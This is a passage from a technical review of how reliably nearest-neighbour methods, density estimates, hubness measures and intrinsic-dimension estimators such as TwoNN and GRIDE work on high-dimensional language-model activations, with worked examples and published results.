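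More data shrinks the neighbourhood very slowly. The expected number of points within a distance $r$ grows like $Nr^d$, so halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes $2^d$ times as many points. That is four times as many in two dimensions and about a million times as many in 20, where an analyst with 10,000 activation vectors would need about ten billion.

Errors in the radius also distort the density estimate. Software for large data sets often uses approximate search, which may return neighbours slightly farther away than the true ones. If the radius is 1% too large, the volume is too large by a factor of $1.01^d$, which is 1.22 at d = 20 and about 5 × 10¹⁷ at d = 4,096. The same 1% error at every point would cancel when the analyst compares densities, but errors that vary from point to point would not.

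### When the intrinsic dimension takes over

For data on a surface, it is wrong to use the ambient dimension in these formulas. In the curled sheet of paper, the number of specks within a distance h grows like h². If an analyst divides by h³ because the room has three dimensions, the estimate doubles every time h halves and never converges, since the specks have a density per unit of area but none per unit of volume.

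The remedy is to divide by $h^d$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. Pelletier showed in 2005 how to build a kernel estimator on a known manifold. In 2009, Ozakin and Gray used straight-line distances in the surrounding space to handle an unknown manifold, and proved that the convergence rate depends on the manifold's dimension. Straight-line distances work because they nearly equal distances along the manifold at short range. On a circle, for example, an arc half a radius long is only 1% longer than the straight line between its ends.

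*Density estimation on an unknown submanifold* (Berenfeld and Hoffmann, 2019) gives more precise conditions. Its estimator also divides by $h^d$, and its guarantee requires a bandwidth below half the reach of the surface. The reach is the largest distance within which every location has a single closest point on the surface. A location midway between two turns of the curled sheet has two closest points, so the reach is at most half the gap between the turns, and the bandwidth must be less than a quarter of that gap. If the surface and density are smooth enough, the rate is the usual $N^{-4/(4+d)}$, whose exponent doesn't depend on the ambient dimension.

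Nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts a quantity at x by averaging its values at the k nearest points, adapts in a similar way. Kpotufe proved in 2011 that its rate at x depends on how fast the share of data in a ball around x grows with the radius, which is what the pointwise dimension measures. The dimension can differ from place to place, and the analyst doesn't have to know it. To use a density estimator, the analyst does have to know the dimension, because d appears in the formula.

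These results need independent samples, and tokens from the same text are not independent, so a million tokens may be equivalent to a far smaller independent sample. The most demanding assumption is that the data lie on the surface, or so close to it that noise off the surface is small compared with the neighbourhood scale. The relevant noise is the total over all coordinates. Suppose points on a ten-dimensional surface in 4,096 dimensions carry independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of the other 4,086 coordinates. The noise alone then puts any two points about 0.9 apart.

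If the kth neighbour of point A is 0.5 away along the surface and that of point B is 1.0 away, the density around A is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the density around B. Noise increases the two distances to about 1.03 and 1.35, which lowers the estimated ratio to 14, too small by a factor of about 70. The estimate still ranks A as denser than B because the noise adds almost the same amount to every squared distance.

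### How PAk uses the intrinsic dimension

Rodriguez and colleagues introduced the point-adaptive k-nearest-neighbour estimator, or PAk, in 2018 for data of this kind. d'Errico, Facco and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic topography of high-dimensional data sets by non-parametric Density Peak clustering*, explain how it works. Around a point, each successive neighbour defines a shell with volume

$$v_l = \omega_d\left(r_l^{\,d} - r_{l-1}^{\,d}\right),$$

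where d is the intrinsic dimension. If the density is constant, these volumes are independent draws from an exponential distribution. The likelihood of the first k shells then has its maximum at k divided by their total volume, which is the ordinary nearest-neighbour estimate before division by N.

PAk then chooses k for each point. It tests, at increasing values of k, whether the densities at the point and at its kth neighbour differ, and it stops when the evidence for a difference is very strong (a p-value of one in a million). By that stage the density has probably already changed, so PAk corrects the estimate by letting the logarithm of the density vary linearly from one neighbour to the next. The error of the log density is

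$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{4k+2}{(k-1)\,k}},$$

or about 0.20 for k = 100 and 0.68 for k = 10.

Neither N nor d appears in this error. It describes the sampling noise under PAk's assumptions, and the true error can be much larger if the dimension is wrong or noise moves points off the manifold. Glielmo and colleagues note that PAk treats the manifold as locally flat, so that distances between neighbours can be taken as distances within it. They argue that measuring volume in the full space would dilute positional information over irrelevant directions. PAk avoids using the wrong exponent for volume, but it still measures distances in the full space, so the noise from those directions remains.

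### Ranking points, locating peaks and giving values

How much these problems matter depends on what a researcher wants from the density.

Ranking points from densest to sparsest is the easiest task. When k and d are the same at every point, the densest point is the one with the smallest $r_k$. The exponent and the volume of the unit ball do not affect the order, so an analyst would get the same ranking with d = 10 or d = 4,096. PAk gets better neighbourhoods by letting k vary between points, but its ranking can then depend on d.

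Rankings still fail if the noise varies. If the noise around A in the earlier example rises from 0.01 to 0.015 per coordinate while B's stays the same, A's radius becomes 1.45, larger than B's 1.35, and A ranks as sparser even though its region is a thousand times denser. Rankings also lose their meaning if the intrinsic dimension varies, because a density per unit of length to the tenth power can't be compared with one per unit of length to the twelfth. If both points have a kth neighbour 0.5 away, the point in the twelve-dimensional region comes out about eight times as dense as the other. If all coordinates are multiplied by ten, which is only a change of units, it comes out about a thirteenth as dense.

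Locating peaks is harder because the estimate must be accurate across a whole region, including the sparse valleys between peaks, so guarantees for a single location are not enough. Strong uniform consistency results bound the largest error anywhere, and *Strong Uniform Consistency with Rates for Kernel Density Estimators with General Kernels* (2020) gives such bounds for manifolds. Chen points out that the bias of a kernel estimate is largest where the density curves most, such as at a sharp peak.

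There may also be no data at the peak of the density. In a sample of 10,000 points from a 20-dimensional Gaussian, the true density at a typical point is roughly 20,000 times lower than at the centre. Even the point closest to the centre usually has only about a ninth of the peak density, and it is almost half as far from the centre as a typical point.

Random fluctuations also create false peaks, so the later version of density-peak clustering merges peaks that rise too little above their saddle. The threshold is the combined error multiplied by Z, which the user sets. With Z = 1.6, a peak must be 1.9 times as dense as the saddle to stay separate if k = 100 at both points, and nearly nine times as dense if k = 10. d'Errico and colleagues warn that when sampling is poor, which happens easily when the intrinsic dimension is high, the analyst must accept a lower Z and a significant probability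 of spurious clusters.

Overestimating the intrinsic dimension d can make noise look significant in this test. At equal k, the difference in log density between peak and saddle is d times the logarithm of the ratio of their radii, while the error depends only on k. Suppose k is 100 at both points and the radius is 5% larger at the saddle than at the peak. With d = 10, the difference is 0.49, below the threshold of 0.64, so the peak merges with its neighbour. With d = 20, the difference is 0.98, so the peak counts as real.

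The method works when the dimension is low enough for the sample size. d'Errico and colleagues applied it to 60,000 MNIST digits, whose intrinsic dimension they estimated as 8. By Silverman's standard, which requires 43,700 points in eight dimensions, this sample was just large enough. The clusters agreed well with the digits, scoring 0.84 where 1 is perfect, although one cluster mixed fours with nines and another mixed ones, twos and sevens.

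Density values are harder to estimate reliably than rankings. A researcher needs them to state how probable an activation vector is or to compare densities between two layers. Every error that a ranking can tolerate makes these values less accurate, including the wrong exponent, a uniform error in the radii, and the noise that turned a ratio of 1,024 into 14. For activations with an intrinsic dimension well above ten, no realistic sample would make the values reliable without strong assumptions about the form of the density.

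### Classification without a density

Some tasks that look like density estimation do not require it. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, only has to find the most common label among a point's k nearest neighbours and assign it to the point. Stone proved in 1977 that the classifier's error rate approaches the lowest possible rate for every distribution of the data, in any finite number of dimensions, if k grows without bound but more slowly than the number of samples.

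Pestov (2011), in *Is the k-NN classifier in high dimensions affected by the curse of dimensionality?*, proved a version of the theorem for approximate neighbours, for data with a density and k growing faster than the logarithm of the sample size. But he also showed that, for data such as a high-dimensional Gaussian, the number of samples must grow exponentially with the dimension to keep the approximate classifier accurate.

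In his example, k = 20 and the search may return any point up to 1.5 times as far away as the 20th nearest neighbour. A ball of that radius held 60 points on average in a data set of low intrinsic dimension and 1,742 in a 14-dimensional Gaussian sample. An approximate search of the Gaussian sample could therefore return almost any 20 of those 1,742 points, and their labels might be badly unrepresentative.

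Pestov then showed that the limit theorem has little to do with dimension. Interleaving the binary digits of all the coordinates turns each point into a single number, and the classifier remains consistent on those numbers, although the operation scrambles distances. On one real data set with 33 coordinates, accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 85.5%, but on another with four coordinates it fell from 89.9% to 65.1%. Because the guarantee holds even after such scrambling, an analyst can't use it to predict how the classifier will do with 10,000 samples.

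He concluded that the dimension relevant to classification should reflect the complexity of the boundary between the classes, not the dimension of the space. If a wide gap separates two classes, a point's neighbours can all have the right label even when a density estimated from their distances would be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

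## Do the activations of real networks show concentrated distances and hubs?

The activations of real networks show both concentrated distances and hubs, but in a milder form than random vectors with as many coordinates would. Duplicate inputs or one oversized coordinate can also distort neighbour lists, and these distortions have little to do with dimension. Researchers have measured hubs more thoroughly than concentration. A hub is a point that is among the k nearest neighbours of far more than k other points.

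### Why points near the mean become hubs

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, count how many other points have x among their k nearest neighbours. They call this count the k-occurrence of x and write it $N_k(x)$. Every point fills k places in its own list, so the average count is always k. As a measure of hubness they use the skewness of the counts,

$$S = \frac{E\left[(N_k - k)^3\right]}{\sigma^3},$$

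where σ is the standard deviation of the counts. The skewness is zero if the counts spread evenly on both sides of k, and large if a few points have very high counts.

A small example adds an eighth point, M, at (15, 16), near the middle of the square, to the earlier points A to G. With k = 1, M is the nearest neighbour of A, B, C and D. M's nearest neighbour is D, G's is E, and E and F are each other's. The counts are therefore 4 for M, 2 for E, 1 for D and F, and 0 for A, B, C and G, with a skewness of 1.3. Points with a count of 0, which appear in no neighbour list, are called antihubs.

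M is a hub because it lies near the middle of its group. In high dimensions, a much smaller advantage is enough to make a point a hub. If we measure from the mean of the data, the squared distance between a query y and a candidate x is, as before, $\|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\,x\cdot y$. The term $\|y\|^2$ is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The term $x\cdot y$ changes from query to query, but $\|x\|^2$ doesn't, so a point slightly closer to the mean has an advantage in every list. In three dimensions this hardly matters, because a query among thousands of points has some candidates close to it. In thousands of dimensions no candidate is close, and the nearest neighbours are just the points whose distances are a few standard deviations below average, so a small constant advantage can put a point in many lists.

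In the Gaussian cloud with 4,096 independent coordinates, points lie about 64 units from the mean. With 10,000 points and k = 10, a point exactly 64 units from the mean appears in about one nearest-neighbour list, while a point only 2% closer, at 62.6 units, appears in roughly 90.

Radovanović and colleagues simulated 10,000 Gaussian points with k = 5 and found a skewness of 0.12 in three dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. They also examined 50 real data sets, none of them neural activations, and found that skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with the estimated intrinsic dimension. To test whether intrinsic dimension was responsible, they shuffled the values of each coordinate among the points, which keeps each coordinate's distribution but removes the dependence between coordinates. Shuffling raised the skewness from 0.8 to 5.5 in a set of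 handwritten digits with 216 coordinates. The hubs in that set lay near the centres of clusters rather than near the mean of all the data.

High dimension alone does not produce hubs. In *GICDM*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) drew 20,000 points in 32 dimensions. A Gaussian sample had strong hubs, but a uniform sample on the surface of a sphere had none, because no point on a sphere is more central than another. They follow Low and colleagues (2013), who traced hubs to density gradients. A point's neighbours tend to lie on its denser side, so points in dense regions appear in more neighbour lists. Collecting more data does not remove these gradients, so it does not remove the hubs.

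Radovanović and colleagues write that hubs do not occur if each point's neighbours are all the points within a fixed radius, rather than its k nearest. Neighbourhood is then mutual, so a point that is a neighbour of many others also has them as its own neighbours. But points near the mean of a Gaussian cloud still have far more neighbours than the rest.

### Hubs in five language models

Nielsen and colleagues ran the most direct test on language models. They tested Pythia, OLMo, OPT, Mistral and Llama 3, which were released between 2022 and 2024 and have roughly seven billion parameters each. The inputs were 50,000 passages of 20 words or punctuation marks from each of three collections: Bookcorpus (books), WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) and Pile10k (mixed text). They took one activation vector per passage, from the last layer at the last token. They called a point a hub if it was among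 the 10 nearest neighbours of at least 100 other points.

They made three comparisons, which gave very different results.

To predict the next token, a language model takes the dot product of the context's vector with the vector of every token in its vocabulary, then converts the results into probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues treat 1 minus a token's probability as its distance from the context, so a context's ten nearest neighbours are the ten most likely next tokens.

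They prove that these distances do not concentrate unless the predictions approach a uniform distribution. The average distance over a vocabulary of v tokens is always 1 − 1/v. The variance is the average squared gap between the probabilities and 1/v, which is zero only if every token is equally likely. By the converse theorem of Durrant and Kabán, a relative variance that stays above zero guarantees some contrast. The guarantee is weak, because this relative variance can't exceed about 1/v, or one in 50,000 for a typical vocabulary. The measured distances are better evidence of contrast, because they reach down to zero where the models are nearly certain of a token.

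All five models nevertheless had about 500 hubs on every collection. The top hub appeared in between 11,700 and 19,300 of the 50,000 lists. The top hubs were newlines, commas and words such as "the" and "and". The number of lists a hub appeared in had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.79 with how often the token occurred in the same collection. For Pythia on Pile10k the correlation was 0.71, but it fell to 0.25 when Nielsen and colleagues took the frequencies from Bookcorpus instead, so the hubs depend on the kind of text. For every model and collection, predictions were more accurate when the top token was a hub. On Pile10k, Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub, compared with 28% for other tokens.

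Researchers compare contexts with other contexts when they look for similar inputs, so this comparison is the most relevant to the analysis of activations. The distances between contexts were partly concentrated. For Pythia on Bookcorpus, every Euclidean distance was above 15 and only two were below 20, but the distances were more spread out than those of a Gaussian cloud with 300 coordinates.

Every model had hubs. Pythia had the most, with 404 on Pile10k, or less than 1% of the contexts. Nielsen and colleagues call these nuisance hubs because they are neighbours of passages on unrelated subjects. For example, one Pythia hub, a citation of work on packing boxes into bins, was a neighbour of a passage about an eviction.

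This judgement rests on examples rather than a count of irrelevant neighbours, and the examples can be interpreted differently. One OLMo hub ends in "The", and the listed contexts that have it as a neighbour end in "for some", "know the" and "the huge". A noun could follow in each case. The model uses the last layer's vector to predict the next token, so contexts on unrelated subjects could be close because similar words can follow them. Such neighbours would mislead someone studying topics but not necessarily someone studying grammar.

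**Vocabulary with vocabulary.** Vocabulary vectors are weights, not activations, but researchers compare them in the same way. Distances concentrated only in Pythia and OPT. In OLMo, Mistral and Llama, distances ranged down to zero but hubs still appeared, so hubs do not require concentrated distances. Most hubs were junk tokens: long runs of spaces, control characters and, in OPT, a token called "madeupword0000". One OPT token was a neighbour of nearly the whole vocabulary. Hubs were scarce only in OLMo with normalised vectors, which had two.

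The skewness values, with ranges over the three collections where contexts are involved, are:

| Model | Context–vocabulary, by probability | Context–context, Euclidean | Context–context, normalised | Vocabulary–vocabulary, Euclidean | Vocabulary–vocabulary, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 53–57 | 9.2–12.4 | 5.1–6.2 | 28 | 16 |
| OLMo | 50–57 | 3.2–3.7 | 3.3–3.7 | 48 | 2.9 |
| OPT | 52–58 | 6.2–11.0 | 6.1–11.0 | 134 | 188 |
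| Mistral | 41–45 | 7.4–43.3 | unreliable | 56 | 48 |
| Llama | 87–90 | 3.7–5.6 | 3.1–3.9 | 120 | 52 |

The missing entry for Mistral is a skewness of 70.69 in all three collections, which is almost certainly an error. The skewness would be exactly 70.69 if the same ten contexts filled all 50,000 lists, but the same rows show at least 139 hubs and no context that appears more than 596 times.

The differences in the first column mostly reflect vocabulary size. If the same tokens are hubs, adding tokens that never appear raises the skewness in proportion to the square root of the vocabulary size. Pythia has about 50,000 tokens, Mistral 32,000 and Llama 128,000. Scaling Pythia's skewness of 53 on Pile10k accordingly gives 42 for Mistral and 85 for Llama, close to the measured 42 and 87. So Llama's predictions are not more dominated by hubs than Pythia's, and skewness is a poor way to compare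 clouds with different numbers of points.

The context–context columns don't have this problem because every cloud has 50,000 points. Apart from Mistral on Pile10k, all the reliable values in these columns are below the 19.2 that Radovanović and colleagues found for Gaussian points with only 100 coordinates. The sample sizes and k differ, so the comparison is rough, but the activations clearly don't behave like random vectors with thousands of independent coordinates.

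Pythia's training history supports the same conclusion. Its developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, all with the same number of coordinates. On Pile10k, the skewness of the context–context comparison was 1.5 after 512 training steps, 45 after 64,000 and 12 at the end of training. The number of coordinates can't explain these changes, so they must come from what the network has learned and how it spreads its vectors.

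### Evidence from other networks

In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, Nielsen and Hansen (2023) tested four pretrained Sentence-BERT models on three collections of text with k = 10. Sentence-BERT turns a whole text into one vector, typically with 768 coordinates. The skewness ranged from 6.6 to 11.5 on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, but was about 2 for the same models on AG News and Yahoo Answers. An analyst therefore can't judge hubness from the network alone and has to measure it on the data in question.

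Some of the hubs on 20 Newsgroups were blank texts. The collection contains 268 texts that are empty or consist only of spaces. For one model, Nielsen and Hansen found that ten of these texts each appeared in more than 100 nearest-neighbour lists and that 252 appeared in none. The network can't distinguish blank texts, so they get identical vectors. Each one then has hundreds of others at distance zero, and the software must choose ten of them. It apparently chose the same ten nearly every time. Duplicates would create such hubs in any number of dimensions, and removing them does no harm.

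Salvy and colleagues also report hubs in image and audio networks, including in spaces used to judge generated images. A common test counts a real image as covered if a generated image lies close enough to it. A generated image that is a hub can seem to cover many real images, while generated images near a region of antihubs get no credit. In a simulation, Salvy and colleagues drew "real" and "generated" points from separate pairs of spherical shells that did not overlap. Every standard score should have been zero, but none of them was zero in high dimensions.

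There is less direct evidence on concentration. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, June 2026) used only simulated data, despite its title. It drew 500 points at a time from seven distributions with independent coordinates, in up to 10,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, distances became nearly equal, hubs appeared, and small perturbations changed which neighbour was nearest. These results confirm the theory for independent coordinates, but the coordinates of real embeddings depend on each other, so the results do not show that real networks with 768 or 3,072 coordinates have the same problem.

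### Distortions with other causes

Nearest neighbours can be misleading even when a network's activations have few intrinsic dimensions, because a shared mean or a few very large coordinates can dominate comparisons between activations. Researchers described these problems in language models between 2019 and 2024.

In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, three early language models. The average was close to 1 in GPT-2's last layer, whereas it would be near zero if the vectors were spread evenly over all directions. This uneven spread is called anisotropy, and it means that a cosine similarity of 0.95 may not be evidence that two words are related.

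A shared mean is enough to cause it. Write each vector as a common mean m plus an individual part r, and suppose the individual parts are nearly at right angles to m and to each other. The cosine of two unrelated vectors is then about

$$\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2 + \|r\|^2}.$$

If the mean activation vector is three times as long as the part specific to each activation, unrelated activations have a cosine of 0.9. Lopez Fune's simulations show the same effect. For Poisson-distributed coordinates with an average of 3, unrelated vectors have a cosine of about 0.75 in high dimensions, and standardising the coordinates brings it to zero. The mean doesn't affect Euclidean distances, because it cancels when we subtract one vector from another.

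In 2021 Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few coordinates, often only one to three, dominated cosine similarity in models such as GPT-2 and BERT. They called these coordinates rogue dimensions. According to Nielsen and Hansen's summary of the finding, rogue dimensions have values that are far from zero and vary a lot, but they have little influence on the model's output.

Such a coordinate can also disrupt Euclidean distance. Suppose a layer has three neurons. Two sentences about dogs have the vectors P = (1, 0, 10) and Q = (1, 0, −10), and two sentences about cars have the vectors R = (0, 1, 11) and S = (0, 1, −11). The first two coordinates record the subject, and the third records something irrelevant, such as the sentence's position in its text.

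| Pair | Same subject? | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | yes | 20.0 | −0.98 | 1.90 |
| P and R | no | 1.7 | 0.99 | 2.83 |
| P and S | no | 21.0 | −0.99 | 3.46 |

Under both measures, R is the nearest neighbour of P, and every other sentence's nearest neighbour is also on the wrong subject. Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which here is 0.5 for the first two coordinates and 10.5 for the third. Q is then P's nearest neighbour, and R and S are each other's.

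In a real layer, the oversized coordinate can outweigh thousands of others without being very large. If the coordinates are independent and Gaussian, the variance of the squared difference in each coordinate is proportional to the fourth power of that coordinate's standard deviation. So if 4,095 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, a single coordinate with a standard deviation of 8 contributes about as much to the variance of squared distances as all the others combined.

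Sun and colleagues described a more extreme case in 2024. In many large language models, a few individual activations are far larger than typical ones, in some cases 100,000 times larger. These massive activations occur in a few fixed coordinates and on a few tokens, such as the first token, and their values barely change with the input. They are largest in the middle layers, so we may learn little about them from the last-layer measurements by Nielsen and colleagues.

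The effect of these massive values depends on which tokens the analyst includes. If every point has the same massive value, it cancels in Euclidean distances but dominates cosine similarity. With one coordinate at 1,000 and 4,095 others of typical size 1, unrelated vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.996. If only the first token of each text has the massive value, those tokens form a cluster far from the rest, and a clustering method would group them by position rather than meaning.

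Massive activations are more common in some architectures than in others. Qiu and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding a gate, which scales the output of each attention head up or down, reduces massive activations, so an analyst has to check for them in each new model.

### What the remedies achieve

**Centring** subtracts the mean of the data from every vector. It removes the part of anisotropy that comes from a shared mean, and leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. It can also reduce hubs under cosine similarity, because cosine similarity on centred data in effect moves every point to the same distance from the mean. Without centring, if the mean is long compared with the differences between points, cosine similarity ranks neighbours much as Euclidean distance does, so central points are still more likely to be hubs.

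The simulations by Radovanović and colleagues fit this explanation. Cosine similarity produced no hubs for Gaussian coordinates, whose mean is zero, but produced them for uniform coordinates between 0 and 1. Real data are less regular, and Salvy and colleagues note that projecting non-Gaussian data onto a sphere does not remove the hubs, because the points can still be denser in some parts of the sphere than in others.

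**Standardising** handles oversized coordinates that vary across most of the data, as in the example with dogs and cars. It works badly when a few tokens have massive activations. If one token in a thousand has a value of 1,000 in a coordinate where the others have a standard deviation of 1, the overall standard deviation is about 32. Dividing by it nearly erases that coordinate for the other tokens, so leaving the unusual tokens out is better.

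One drawback of standardising is that it gives a coordinate containing only noise the same weight as an informative one. It can also raise the participation ratio and make distances more concentrated, because it evens out the variances. In the earlier cloud with one direction of variance 671 and 4,095 of variance 1, standardising would raise the participation ratio from 50 to 4,096 if each direction were a separate coordinate.

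**Local scaling** adjusts each distance for how close the two points are to their own neighbours. Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, tested a version that replaces the distance d(x, y) with

$$\frac{d(x,y)}{\sqrt{\mu_x\,\mu_y}},$$

where $\mu_x$ is the average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours. A hub near the mean has a small $\mu$, so the division pushes it away from the points that had it as a neighbour.

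Schnitzer and colleagues introduced **mutual proximity**, which uses all the distances, not only the local ones. The similarity of x and y is the fraction of all points that are farther from x than y is and farther from y than x is. A hub may be close to x, but many other points are closer to the hub than x is, so the similarity of x and the hub is low.

Schnitzer and colleagues tried both on 30 data sets of text, music, images, gene activity and other measurements. With k = 5, average skewness fell from 2.5 to 0.94 with local scaling and to 0.29 with mutual proximity. Nearest-neighbour classification improved mainly where hubness had been high. In the most extreme case, a set of Twitter messages about musicians, accuracy rose from 27% to 53% with local scaling and to 51% with mutual proximity. Where skewness was 1.4 or less, few changes were statistically significant.

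Researchers disagree about whether to apply local scaling repeatedly, until the average neighbour distance is the same for every point. Schnitzer and colleagues thought the gain too small to justify the computation. Salvy and colleagues found that the repeated version reduced hubness more than any other method they tried, on all 17 combinations of data set and network. Salvy and colleagues' evidence is more relevant here because it comes from neural network representations.

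Nielsen and Hansen measured the effect on text vectors. They first replaced the values of each coordinate with random draws from a standard Gaussian, keeping the original order, and scaled every vector to length 1. They then applied mutual proximity. On 20 Newsgroups, the results for the pretrained models were:

| Model | Skewness before | Skewness after | Classification error before | Classification error after |
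|---|---|---|---|---|
| multi-qa-distilbert-cos-v1 | 7.58 | 1.89 | 31.8% | 28.9% |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 11.45 | 1.88 | 32.4% | 30.0% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 11.53 | 1.98 | 29.5% | 27.2% |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | 6.61 | 2.05 | 32.2% | 29.6% |

The skewness fell by 69% to 83%, but the error fell by only 7% to 9% of its original value, so most of the misclassified texts must have been misclassified for another reason. Even the improvement can't all be attributed to reduced hubness, because the treatment also evens out oversized coordinates, as Nielsen and Hansen point out. It also separates the blank texts, since identical values receive different random draws. On AG News and Yahoo Answers, where hubness was already low, the error hardly changed.

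Mutual proximity alone raised the skewness for one model on 20 Newsgroups from 8.8 to 21.0, even though it made most neighbour lists more balanced. Nielsen and Hansen also computed the Robin Hood score, the share of places in neighbour lists that would have to be reassigned for all points to have equal counts. It fell from 0.35 to 0.20. The two scores moved in opposite directions because mutual proximity left ten of the blank texts with very high counts, and skewness is sensitive to a few extreme values. It therefore helps to look at both scores and at the hubs themselves. The software package *scikit-hubness* (2019) measures hubness and includes several methods for reducing it.

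Local scaling and mutual proximity are suitable for neighbour lists but not for preparing data for density estimation. The standard density estimate compares points by the distance to their kth neighbour, and local scaling removes most of the differences in that distance. Repeating local scaling enough times gives every point the same average distance to its neighbours, which removes any density peaks in the original activations.

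## How many dimensions do activations occupy by the usual estimates?

Most published estimates of the intrinsic dimension of language-model activations fall between about 5 and 40, in layers with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. Researchers calculate them from the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours. Their methods differ mainly in how many neighbours they use, and so in the scale at which they measure dimension.

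### TwoNN: two distances per point

Facco and colleagues introduced TwoNN, the most common estimator, in 2017. It uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a space of many dimensions, a small increase in a ball's radius adds a lot of volume, so the second neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than the first. Ratios r₂/r₁ close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension.

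To make this exact, suppose the density is constant out to the second neighbour. As in the derivation of PAk, the ball that reaches the first neighbour and the shell between the first and the second then have volumes v₁ and v₂ that are independent draws from the same exponential distribution. Multiplying a radius by μ multiplies the volume by $\mu^d$, so r₂/r₁ exceeds μ exactly when v₂ exceeds $(\mu^d-1)\,v_1$. The chance that one such draw exceeds c times the other is 1/(1 + c), which gives

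$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \mu\right) = \mu^{-d}.$$

This is a Pareto law with exponent d, and it depends on neither the density nor the ambient dimension. When d is 2, a quarter of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first, compared with about one point in a million when d is 20.

The logarithm of a Pareto-distributed ratio follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The maximum-likelihood estimate of d is therefore one divided by the average log ratio:

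$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}\right)}.$$

An average log ratio of 0.05 gives a dimension $d$ of 20. If the ratios are independent, the sampling error is about $d/\sqrt{N}$. For $d = 20$, that is 0.2 with 10,000 points and about 0.5 with 1,800.

For the seven points A to G in the first example, the formula gives 5.7, although they lie in a plane. Four of them form a rough square, and each corner has two neighbours at equal or nearly equal distances. This regular spacing brings the ratios closer to 1, which raises the estimate.

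Some researchers fit a line instead of averaging. They compute the share of points whose ratio exceeds μ, plot its negative logarithm against log μ, and use the slope as d. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* uses this version after discarding the 10% of points with the largest ratios.

### Levina–Bickel and GRIDE: more neighbours

Levina and Bickel had already published an estimator in 2004 that uses k neighbours of each point:

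$$\hat d(x) = \frac{k-1}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_{k-1})}.$$

It also assumes that density is constant, but out to the kth neighbour. Papers usually call it "the MLE", for maximum-likelihood estimator, although TwoNN maximises a likelihood too.

The formula gives a separate estimate at every point. Levina and Bickel combined these estimates with an ordinary average. MacKay and Ghahramani proposed in 2005 to average the inverses and then invert the result, which for k = 2 is exactly the TwoNN formula. Even on ideal data, the ordinary average is too high by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2). That is an overestimate of 10% at k = 12 and 4.5% at k = 24, the ends of the range used in *Geometry of Decision Making*.

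GRIDE, which Denti and colleagues published in 2022, compares the distances to the kth and the 2kth neighbours. A ball with twice as many neighbours has about twice the volume, so its radius is larger by a factor of about $2^{1/d}$. That is 41% in two dimensions and 3.5% in 20. The exact distribution of the ratio μ is

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d}{B(k,k)}\;\mu^{-kd-1}\left(1-\mu^{-d}\right)^{k-1},$$

where B is the beta function. For k = 1 this is the Pareto law again. For larger k, software searches for the d that makes the observed ratios most likely.

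GRIDE's advantage is that k sets the neighbourhood scale. At small k, noise can hide the dimension of the surface, and at large k, curvature or changing density across the neighbourhood can distort the result. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) therefore raised k in powers of two and looked for a range over which the estimate hardly changed. They chose k by eye, once for each combination of model and text collection, and used values between 16 and 128 for ordinary text. Halving or doubling k changed the estimates very little.

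Another way to reach a larger scale is to keep only a random subset of the data, which leaves neighbours farther apart. Glielmo and colleagues point out that this makes the estimate noisier, and that picking the right scale is often not straightforward with either method.

### Why linear methods count more dimensions

A simpler method uses principal component analysis (PCA) to count the perpendicular directions needed to retain a chosen share of the variance, such as 90%. The participation ratio gives a similar count without a threshold. Both measure how many linear directions the whole cloud of activations extends in, whereas the neighbour-based estimators measure how the data vary close to each point.

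The linear and intrinsic counts can agree if the data lie on a flat sheet, but curvature makes the linear count larger. A circle has one intrinsic dimension but needs two linear ones. For a dense sample of the earlier curve of cosines and sines, TwoNN would give about 1, but the participation ratio is 4,096 because the curve keeps bending into new directions.

PCA can also give the lower estimate, because a 90% variance threshold discards directions in which the data vary only a little, and a neighbour-based estimator may still count them.

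### The rise and fall across layers

The first systematic measurements came from image networks. In 2019 Ansuini and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of activations rises over the early layers of an image classifier and falls towards the output, a profile that later papers call the hunchback. In 2021 Pope and colleagues reported that common image datasets have far fewer intrinsic dimensions than each image has pixels, and that networks learn lower-dimensional datasets more easily.

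In 2023 Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues extended the layer-by-layer measurements to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In transformers trained on images and on protein sequences, they found an early peak in dimension, then a valley, and less consistent signs of a second peak. They also ran a preliminary test on one language model.

Cheng and colleagues then studied the five language models that Nielsen and colleagues tested for hubs, using passages from the same three text collections. Each model has 32 layers, and its activation vectors have 4,096 coordinates. They made each estimate from the last-token vectors of 10,000 passages, each 20 words or punctuation marks long. The estimated dimension was on the order of 10 throughout. In four of the models it began to rise at about layer 6 or 7, peaked, and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In OPT it was high from about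 layer 17 to layer 23. Every model also had a second peak near the output, but only OLMo's was as high as the first.

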